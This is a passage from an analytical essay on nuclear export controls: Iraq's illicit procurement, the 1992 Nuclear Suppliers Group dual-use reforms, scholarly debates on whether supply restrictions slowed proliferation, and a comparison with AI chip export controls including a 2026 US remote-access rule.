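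On 7 July Iraq admitted that it had worked on three enrichment methods, including centrifuges and a chemical process. It also declared nearly 400 tonnes of previously unreported natural uranium, some of it imported from Brazil, Niger and Portugal. In September, inspectors seized documents in Baghdad that described work on a nuclear weapon.

The eighth inspection, in November 1991, concentrated on Iraq's purchases. The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1991) contains the inspection report, which describes a "large, secure and highly successful procurement network". Iraq's atomic energy commission ordered through other state bodies, bought directly and through foreign intermediaries, and finished some goods in Iraq.

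The magnet cores show how these methods worked together. A large West European foundry received an order for six iron pieces from Iraq's State Electric Establishment and shipped them straight to Iraq. At about the same time, a European company ordered 28 more, six of them to the same specifications. The foundry sent these to a German port, where someone redirected them. Iraqi workshops did the final machining. The inspectors concluded that the foundry might have known who the customer was, but that the rough castings gave no clue to their purpose. But they thought the makers of equipment for centrifuges, some of which came with fittings tailored to the job, must have known or could have inferred what it was for.

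The 1978 trigger list covered equipment specially designed to separate uranium isotopes, but it did not name the general-purpose machines used to make or run centrifuges. Comparing what inspectors found with the NSG's 1992 list shows roughly how much of this gap the list closed. For most of these goods, the 1992 controls applied only above a certain level of performance.

| Equipment found in Iraq | Likely use | Named on the 1992 dual-use list |
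|---|---|---|
| Flow-forming machine | Shaping centrifuge rotors | Yes |
| Computer-controlled machine tools | Making centrifuge parts | Yes |
| Balancing machines | Balancing rotors | Yes |
| High-frequency converters (inverters) | Driving centrifuges | Yes |
| Electron-beam welder with a rotor fixture | Joining rotor parts | Not by name, but perhaps covered as rotor assembly equipment |
| Oxidation furnace | Making centrifuge parts | No |
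| Cold isostatic press | Possibly shaping explosive charges | Yes |
| Rough iron castings | Magnet cores for electromagnetic separation | No, though complete separators are |

Selling an item that was not on the NSG list could still be illegal, because some governments had their own controls. The Iraqi evidence is unusually good. According to exportcontrols.info's *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks*, Iraq is the only country that sought nuclear weapons illicitly and then described its buying methods in detail, which it did after losing a war. Even so, Iraqi officials had removed makers' name tags and serial numbers, and painted over markings between one inspection and the next.

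Procurement and inspection records are biased toward cases where export controls failed. SIPRI's *Reforming Nuclear Export Controls* describes the known cases in which states diverted foreign supplies to weapons as export control failures, but a control that works seldom produces a case to study. If a firm turned an order away, or a buyer never placed one because they expected a refusal, there may be no record of it. The records from Pakistan and Iraq are therefore good evidence of where the controls failed, but they provide little evidence of how much the controls stopped.

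### How far Iraq explains the reform

The Hague meeting took place on 5–7 March 1991, two months before the first inspection in Iraq and four months before Iraq admitted to its enrichment work. The discovery of Iraq's secret programme is often credited with reviving the NSG, and Stewart calls it the primary driver, but the inspectors' findings came too late to be the reason the Dutch called the meeting. Some governments did already suspect Iraq.

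Carlton Thorne said that the dual-use problem "was not suddenly discovered". A 1978 American law required controls on dual-use goods, and the United States had been urging other countries to adopt them ever since. It began serious talks on a common arrangement in mid-1990. In January 1991 an American delegation visited London, Paris, Bonn, Brussels and Stockholm to gather support. It was due to fly on to Rome when the Gulf War began, but went home and continued the effort through diplomatic channels. On 21 February Thorne chaired an informal meeting in The Hague, where he presented drafts of the guidelines and the list. The Western allies were also removing some nuclear-related goods from the CoCom list, which gave governments another reason to want a replacement.

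The Dutch hosts were careful to call the March plenary a meeting of "adherents", not of a club. Soviet officials had at first suggested including large customers such as India, but then welcomed the meeting as planned. All 26 adhering states came. They were the fifteen of 1978 and the twelve later ones, minus East Germany, which no longer existed. They set up an American-chaired working group, which wrote the dual-use rules in four week-long sessions between then and January 1992.

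The war and the inspections probably explain this speed. Thorne gave the war much of the credit for the early agreement, and the working group was negotiating while inspectors were publishing what Iraq had bought.

Iraq's case explains much less about the other 1992 reform, which made full-scope safeguards a condition of supply. Iraq had already accepted such safeguards, so the rule would not have blocked any sales to it. Suppliers had also begun adopting the rule earlier, Japan in 1989 and Germany in 1990, and a committee at the 1990 NPT review conference called on all suppliers to do the same.

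France was the main remaining obstacle. By March 1991 it had let others know it was ready to accept full-scope safeguards and was reconsidering the NPT. It announced in June that it would join and did so on 3 August 1992. Stewart attributes the French decision partly to Iraq and partly to the end of the Cold War, after which staying outside the treaty damaged French credibility on disarmament more than it showed independence. Iraq may therefore have helped bring about the full-scope rule by changing French policy, even though the rule did not address what Iraq had done.

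### The rules adopted in Warsaw

Twenty-seven states, now including Austria, met in Warsaw from 31 March to 3 April 1992. In its public statement, the Nuclear Suppliers Group (1992) announced a list of some 65 dual-use items and guidelines for selling them. The text is in the IAEA's *Communications Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for the Export* (1992), which forms Part 2 of INFCIRC/254. Suppliers should refuse to transfer a listed item in three situations:

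- The buyer is in a non-nuclear-weapon state and would use the item for nuclear explosives or in nuclear fuel-cycle work without safeguards.
- There is an unacceptable risk that someone will divert it to such uses.
- The transfer would be contrary to the aim of preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

The last ground leaves the most to a government's judgment, and the rules for nuclear goods had no equivalent until 1994. The first ground applies only to non-nuclear-weapon states, which suited members that had nuclear weapons. The British defence ministry, for example, had worried that the controls might make it harder to buy parts for Britain's weapons.

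To judge the risk, a government considers whether the buyer's country belongs to the NPT or a similar treaty and has full-scope safeguards. If the country belongs to no such treaty, the government asks whether it has uninspected nuclear plants or is building any. The government also considers whether the item suits the stated use and the use suits the buyer, whether the item is meant for enrichment or reprocessing, and how far the country's policies support non-proliferation. Finally, it considers the buyer's own record, including any secret purchases, diverted goods or earlier refusals.

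Before approving a sale, the supplier should get a statement of how and where the buyer will use the item, and an assurance that neither the item nor any copy will be used for a forbidden purpose. If the buyer's country does not follow the guidelines, the supplier should also get the right to approve any resale to a third country.

British negotiators had doubted that guidelines and a list would be enough. In a statement to the working group, summarised in NonProArchive's *Pages 54-57 from FCO 177-96* (2023), they raised the idea of denial notices, by which a government that refuses a licence informs the other members. A memorandum accompanying the guidelines adopted this system. Members keep the notices confidential because publishing them would prompt the buyer to disguise its next order better.

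These changes would have mattered for Pakistan's inverters. Suppose a Pakistani company orders some from a European firm in 1978 and says they are for a textile mill. The 1978 trigger list includes centrifuge assemblies but not inverters, and these were designed for industry. The guidelines therefore require neither safeguards nor a promise not to use them for nuclear explosives. Under clause 15 of the IAEA text, suppliers should "exercise prudence", so a cautious government might still refuse, as Britain eventually did under its own law. But that government has no duty to tell the other suppliers, and the company can try a firm in another country.

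Under the 1992 rules, the firm needs a licence to export inverters suitable for centrifuges. Its government asks where the mill is and whether a mill needs inverters like these. Pakistan is outside the NPT, has an uninspected enrichment plant and has bought secretly before. Officials can refuse the licence if the risk of diversion is unacceptable, without proving that the story about the mill is false. If they refuse, they notify the other members, so other governments know about the order if the buyer tries a supplier in their countries.

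The company still has ways around the rules. It can buy from a country outside the group, set up a front company in a country with a clean record, or order the inverters in pieces. Each government promised to take what action it could on piecemeal orders, but the members were still looking for "a workable definition for component parts". The rules also depend on national law, which took time to change. The dual-use arrangement took effect on 1 January 1993, but the United States was still revising its own list to match in March 1994 (Federal Register, 1994). Stewart argues in a book chapter that these reforms were too limited to deal with the risks of nuclear-related trade in general.

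The separate full-scope rule applies only to sales of trigger-list goods to non-nuclear-weapon states. Members may still honour old contracts with a country that lacks full-scope safeguards, and may supply it with items essential to running existing safeguarded plants safely. Dual-use sales do not require full-scope safeguards, so a country without them can still buy a machine tool for a car factory if the seller's government believes the buyer's explanation.

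In Warsaw the members did not get beyond "restraint" on enrichment and reprocessing exports, a rule they tightened only in 2011. Suppliers should now sell such plants and technology only to NPT members that fully comply with the treaty, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New Nuclear Suppliers Group guidelines for the export of sensitive technologies* (2011).

### India's exemption and disputes over membership

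The full-scope rule soon caused disputes over India, whose test had led to the group. Other members raised concerns when Russia agreed in 1994 to supply India with enriched uranium and a nuclear power plant. In September 2008, at American urging, the members agreed to exempt India from the rule. India promised to separate its civil nuclear plants from its military ones, put the civil ones under IAEA safeguards, and continue its moratorium on nuclear tests. Suppliers could now sell India reactors and fuel while its military plants stayed closed to inspectors, much as clause 4 of the 1978 guidelines had allowed. The 2011 rule still prevents India from buying enrichment and reprocessing plants because it remains outside the NPT.

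The group has also grown, from 34 members in 1997 to 48 in 2013, when Serbia joined. India and Pakistan both applied in 2016. China has insisted that new members belong to the NPT, and because admission requires consensus, China alone can keep India out. Indian officials have replied that France was in the group for years before it joined the treaty.

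## What market theory, cross-country studies and the comparison with AI chips show

Diplomatic and procurement records cover only particular sales. To judge whether fewer countries got nuclear weapons because of the NSG, researchers have to compare many countries over decades, including those that never tried to buy a sensitive plant.

### Gheorghe's market theory

*Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe, 2019) argues that the spread of nuclear weapons depends largely on how intensely suppliers compete. Gheorghe's account of the market includes suppliers, buyers and the great powers, which she calls "thwarters" because they try to stop sales that would help a buyer develop nuclear weapons. She has since written a book on the subject, *Market of Doom*.

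When several sellers want the same order, each may offer a lower price, a better product or looser conditions, and any of these can help a weapons programme. A buyer can spend the money it saves on military work, and a larger reactor produces more spent fuel, and so more plutonium. A seller that insists on inspections may lose the order to one that does not. Sellers feel this pressure even when they negotiate with a buyer alone, because they know the buyer could go elsewhere.

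India's first reactor purchases show how this worked. In 1951 France offered India a research reactor that the two countries would study and build together over five years, under French authority. Indian officials told other Western governments enough about the talks to keep them interested, and a British official worried that Britain was "running a bad third" behind France and the United States. In 1955 Britain supplied the design for APSARA, a better reactor than the one France had offered, and left India with more control. That July Homi Bhabha accepted an invitation to Moscow just as the Americans were arranging another reactor near Bombay.

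Gheorghe illustrates the buyer's advantage with the formula for combinations, n!/(r!(n−r)!), which gives the number of ways to choose r sellers from n. A buyer that has ten sellers and makes four compete at a time has 10!/(4!×6!) = 210 possible bids. This is a poor measure of bargaining power, because making all ten compete at once would put them under the most pressure, but the formula would then give only one combination. Differences between the sellers' conditions matter more. If all ten require the same inspections, the buyer can still bargain over the price but cannot avoid the inspections.

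Great powers can organise a cartel that bars sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants and requires safeguards on other nuclear sales. Gheorghe argues that their success depends on how many great powers there are and how intense their rivalry is. A single dominant power does not need a rival's consent. Two powers on tolerable terms can each restrain their own allies, but several powers will find it hard to agree. She therefore expects nuclear weapons to spread quickly in the early Cold War, more slowly after 1974, and hardly at all after the Soviet Union collapsed.

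### The test and its small numbers

To test the theory, Gheorghe identified the suppliers of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment and reprocessing plants, using documents from twenty archives. She then compared the market with the number of nuclear-armed states in three periods.

| Period | Great powers | Expected spread | States that gained or gave up weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
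| 1945–74 | Two, intense rivalry | Steep growth | 7 gained |
| 1975–90 | Two, milder rivalry | Slowdown | 2 gained |
| 1991–2014 | One | Levelling off | 1 gained (North Korea), 1 gave up (South Africa) |

The results fit the theory, but there are only ten cases. If the ten dates had fallen at random across the seventy years, seven or more would have landed in the first thirty about 8 percent of the time. Two of the seven early cases, the United States and Britain, are also missing from Gheorghe's list of states whose programmes the nuclear market helped.

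Her stronger evidence is that sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants fell sharply after 1975. But she counted only whole facilities, so her figures would leave out Pakistan's purchases of inverters and Iraq's purchases of machine tools. Part of the fall may therefore reflect a shift from buying plants to buying parts. The number of states seeking a bomb, or the ability to make one quickly, also fell, from twelve in 1975–80 to one, Saudi Arabia, in 2014. A tighter market could have caused this decline, but so could a loss of interest in the weapons, which her theory does not try to explain.

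The NSG's own history also fits the theory imperfectly. Gheorghe calls the group a highly effective cartel from 1975, but its members went more than thirteen years without meeting while its guidelines were in force. She also writes that members agreed after 1991 to ban sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants, but until 2011 the guidelines called only for restraint.

Her case studies help to show what stopped a buyer. South Korea wanted heavy-water reactors from Canada and a reprocessing plant from France. France promised Washington to withdraw if compensated, and Canada threatened to withhold its reactors. The United States threatened to cut off funding for reactors it had already sold and to end all nuclear trade. Seoul began to back down in January 1976, the month the suppliers adopted their guidelines, so most of this pressure came before them. South Korea also relied on the United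 States for its defence, which gave Washington leverage that few sellers have over a customer.

Romania is a less convincing success for the cartel. In the late 1960s Canada made Romania such a generous offer that the head of Canada's state nuclear company asked, "Are we that desperate?!" In 1978, the year the IAEA published the guidelines, a French firm sold Romania hot cells, shielded chambers in which technicians can separate plutonium from spent fuel. The French price was much lower than the American one, and the inspections were less intrusive. Romanian scientists extracted some plutonium in about 1985. Romania gave up its ambitions only after the overthrow of Nicolae Ceaușescu in 1989. Gheorghe stresses that by then the country could not buy what it needed abroad, but the change of government may explain the decision just as well.

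Early (2020), in *Article Review 136*, finds the theory persuasive in part but thinks other causes explain the trends more easily. The NPT and nuclear-weapon-free zones gained strength over the same decades, and since 2004 a UN Security Council resolution has obliged every state to control strategic exports. Suppliers may also have learned from India's test which technologies were unsafe to share. If so, they would have sold less even without a cartel.

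Learning cannot be the whole explanation, because West Germany knew about India's test as well as anyone and still would not join the London talks unless all the other key suppliers did. A seller afraid of losing orders would do the same. But the NSG, the NPT and the suppliers' new caution all emerged within a few years of one another, and ten cases are too few to separate their effects. Gheorghe predicts that weapons will spread faster as China and Russia challenge American dominance. Early suggests waiting to see, and thinks a sharp increase in proliferation over ten to twenty years would favour her theory over its rivals.

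### What sensitive assistance adds

In *Importing the Bomb*, Kroenig (2009) examines whether foreign help makes a country more likely to get the bomb, using data on 156 countries from 1945 to 2000. He counts three kinds of help as "sensitive nuclear assistance": help designing or building a weapon, significant quantities of weapons-grade material, and help building an enrichment or reprocessing plant. He does not count ordinary reactors.

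Kroenig uses a Cox proportional-hazards model, which estimates how much each factor changes a country's yearly chance of first acquiring nuclear weapons. The model also accounts for wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances with nuclear powers, type of government and trade. Sensitive assistance raised the yearly chance by 711 percent, to about eight times that of a similar country without help. Among the 18 countries that had weapons programmes, the increase was 338 percent. The second figure is more useful because countries that want a bomb are more likely both to seek help and to build one, and comparing only countries with programmes removes some of that bias.

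Only nine countries acquired weapons in the period, and only three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan) had received such help. The finding held when Kroenig removed each of these three in turn. But his standard error for the 18 countries implies a 95 percent range of about 1.1 to 17 times the risk, so the direction of the effect is much clearer than its size. How individual cases are coded also matters. Kroenig does not count India as a recipient, although Gheorghe considers American reprocessing technology essential to India's 1974 test.

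The list of recipients also suggests that NSG members tightened their practice over several years and that determined buyers then turned to suppliers outside the group. Taiwan, Iraq, Brazil and Egypt first received sensitive assistance between 1975 and 1980, from France, Italy or West Germany, all founders or early members. After 1980 each new recipient (Iran, Algeria, Libya and North Korea) got its help from China or Pakistan, which were not members at the time.

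Industrial capacity, which export controls can do little to limit, had an even larger effect in Kroenig's model than foreign help. Countries that made their own steel and could generate more than 5,000 megawatts of electricity had roughly thirty times the proliferation risk of other countries.

### Kemp's objection: states can build centrifuges themselves

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that nearly all states could now make a basic gas centrifuge without foreign help or any material that export controls could cover. He studied the history of about twenty centrifuge programmes and told MIT News' *3 Questions* that he had interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. He concluded that the technical barrier gradually disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s because ordinary manufacturing improved while the machines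 stayed much the same.

Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that fourteen countries in the study obtained centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources. In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, writes that thirteen of twenty did so without outside help. Kemp, quoted in Milan's *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025), estimates that a plant able to make one bomb's worth of uranium a year might cost as little as $20 million and would fit in a school cafeteria. American officials worried about this early on. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) describes a report from more than fifty years earlier in which a contractor judged that a small secret centrifuge plant "would not be too difficult to build".

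The countries that caused the most alarm nevertheless bought abroad. *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation* states that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea could not make centrifuges unaided and relied on foreign procurement. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008), an earlier article that Kemp co-wrote, traces the technology from the Netherlands to Pakistan and on to Libya, Iran and North Korea.

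Both accounts can be right, since a state that could eventually make parts may still buy them to save time. Kemp's independent builders also include industrial countries such as Italy and Sweden, whose success is weaker evidence of what Libya could have done. He accepts that Libya, and possibly Iraq, could not run a research programme well enough, and that export controls made this weakness worse. He also thinks controls still limit high-performance centrifuges and other routes to a bomb.

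If Kemp is right, controls on centrifuges mostly delay a programme and seldom stop it. Jenkins compares this view to that of Niels Bohr and Robert Oppenheimer, who expected controls to be only a temporary hurdle. Kroenig's figures can't show whether controls delay programmes or stop them, because they measure yearly risk. Suppose a country has a 1 percent chance each year of getting a bomb without help and a 4.4 percent chance with it. After twenty years, the chance that it has one is 18 percent without help and 59 percent with it. After fifty years, the chances are 39 and 89 percent. In this example, denying help looks like prevention over a short period, but many of the countries denied it eventually get a bomb.

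Delay can still keep a country from getting the bomb if its government changes its mind in the meantime. Before France cancelled its sale, American intelligence analysts thought South Korea could have a weapon within ten years. By 1981 a new president, Chun Doo-hwan, had decided to give up the effort. A control that gained five or six years was enough there, but it would not have been enough for a government that kept wanting the bomb for thirty years. For such cases, Kemp recommends addressing the security fears and desire for status that lead states to want one.

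### The comparison with AI chips

Some writers on AI policy want governments to control advanced AI chips, the specialised processors used to train and run AI models, much as they control nuclear goods. Nuclear history shows where such controls tend to fail, for instance when a seller stays outside the group or a useful part is not on the list. But it can't establish that chip controls would work, because that depends on facts about chips, such as how many firms can make them and how much a developer can do with fewer of them.

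Chips look easier to control than the dual-use goods on the NSG's list because fewer firms make them. Belfield (2024) reports in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that each of those goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three, based in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. The comparison is less favourable than it looks, because dual-use goods such as machine tools were always the hardest part of the nuclear trade to control. Belfield's figures do not compare chips with enrichment plants or fissile material, which are closer to what he wants chips to be.

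Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the NPT. Its members would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to states that comply with the safeguards of a new international AI agency. Chips become outdated within a few years, so a buyer could not stockpile them and would have to stay on good terms with the sellers, much as India's Tarapur power station needed American fuel. He acknowledges that the agreement would encourage smuggling and home-grown chip industries, and that excluded states might resent it as many resent the NPT.

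In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare AI chips to uranium, whose owners could negotiate treaties and limit the spread of weapons. They want governments to monitor shipments, keep inventories and use chips that report their location. But these measures are meant to keep chips from terrorists and small "pariah states". They rely instead on the threat of sabotage against dangerous AI projects to restrain rival great powers. Their argument therefore gives only limited support for chip controls against a country as large as China.

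AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) rejects the comparison, arguing that AI has no counterpart to plutonium or enriched uranium that a cartel could withhold. Chips come closest, but smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers to China, and Chinese firms may eventually learn to make their own. A trained model is also software, and many developers publish theirs. Unlike a stolen bomb design, which still requires fissile material, a copied model is already the finished product.

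The point about copying is the more damaging of these, but it has limits. A copied model still needs chips to run, and running millions of copies takes many chips. So even if chip controls could not keep existing models from a country, they could limit how much it uses AI and whether it can train the next model.

Better algorithms also weaken chip controls by letting developers reach the same ability with less computing. Belfield's plan assumes that progress will keep coming mainly from more computing power, and he says the case for the plan would be much weaker otherwise. According to AI Frontiers, more efficient algorithms and model designs can greatly improve performance, and high-end chips may stop being the main limit if ever larger training runs fail to bring breakthroughs. Developers need chips to test new algorithms, so a shortage would probably slow these gains but not stop them.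 A nuclear weapon, by contrast, needs a minimum amount of fissile material, and no improvement in design has brought that amount near zero.

### Chip controls in late 2026

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but a Chinese company can train a model on chips that it rents in a foreign data centre. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, sets out the terms of a new rule that addresses this problem and took effect on 19 November 2026. The NSG never had this problem, because a state cannot make a bomb from plutonium that stays in another country.

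Exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance" (a measure of chip speed), or about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days to obtain a licence.

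The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because American officials fear that buyers there will pass them on. Qualifying users with American headquarters are exempt. The rule withdraws most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system. The withdrawn parts include the provision aimed most directly at copying, a control on model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

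The US government had already announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, after industry and American partners and allies protested. The episode shows that affected states can influence the controls even though they have no vote on them. Companies and others can comment on the new rule until 19 January 2027.

The November rule is American law rather than an agreement among suppliers, although it also covers chips that foreign firms make with American technology. In 2024, Belfield described the wider controls as a de facto regime, which the United States began largely alone and allies such as Japan and the Netherlands later joined. These governments coordinate their national rules, but the Secure Chips Agreement would give them common conditions of sale, as the 1978 guidelines did for nuclear exporters.
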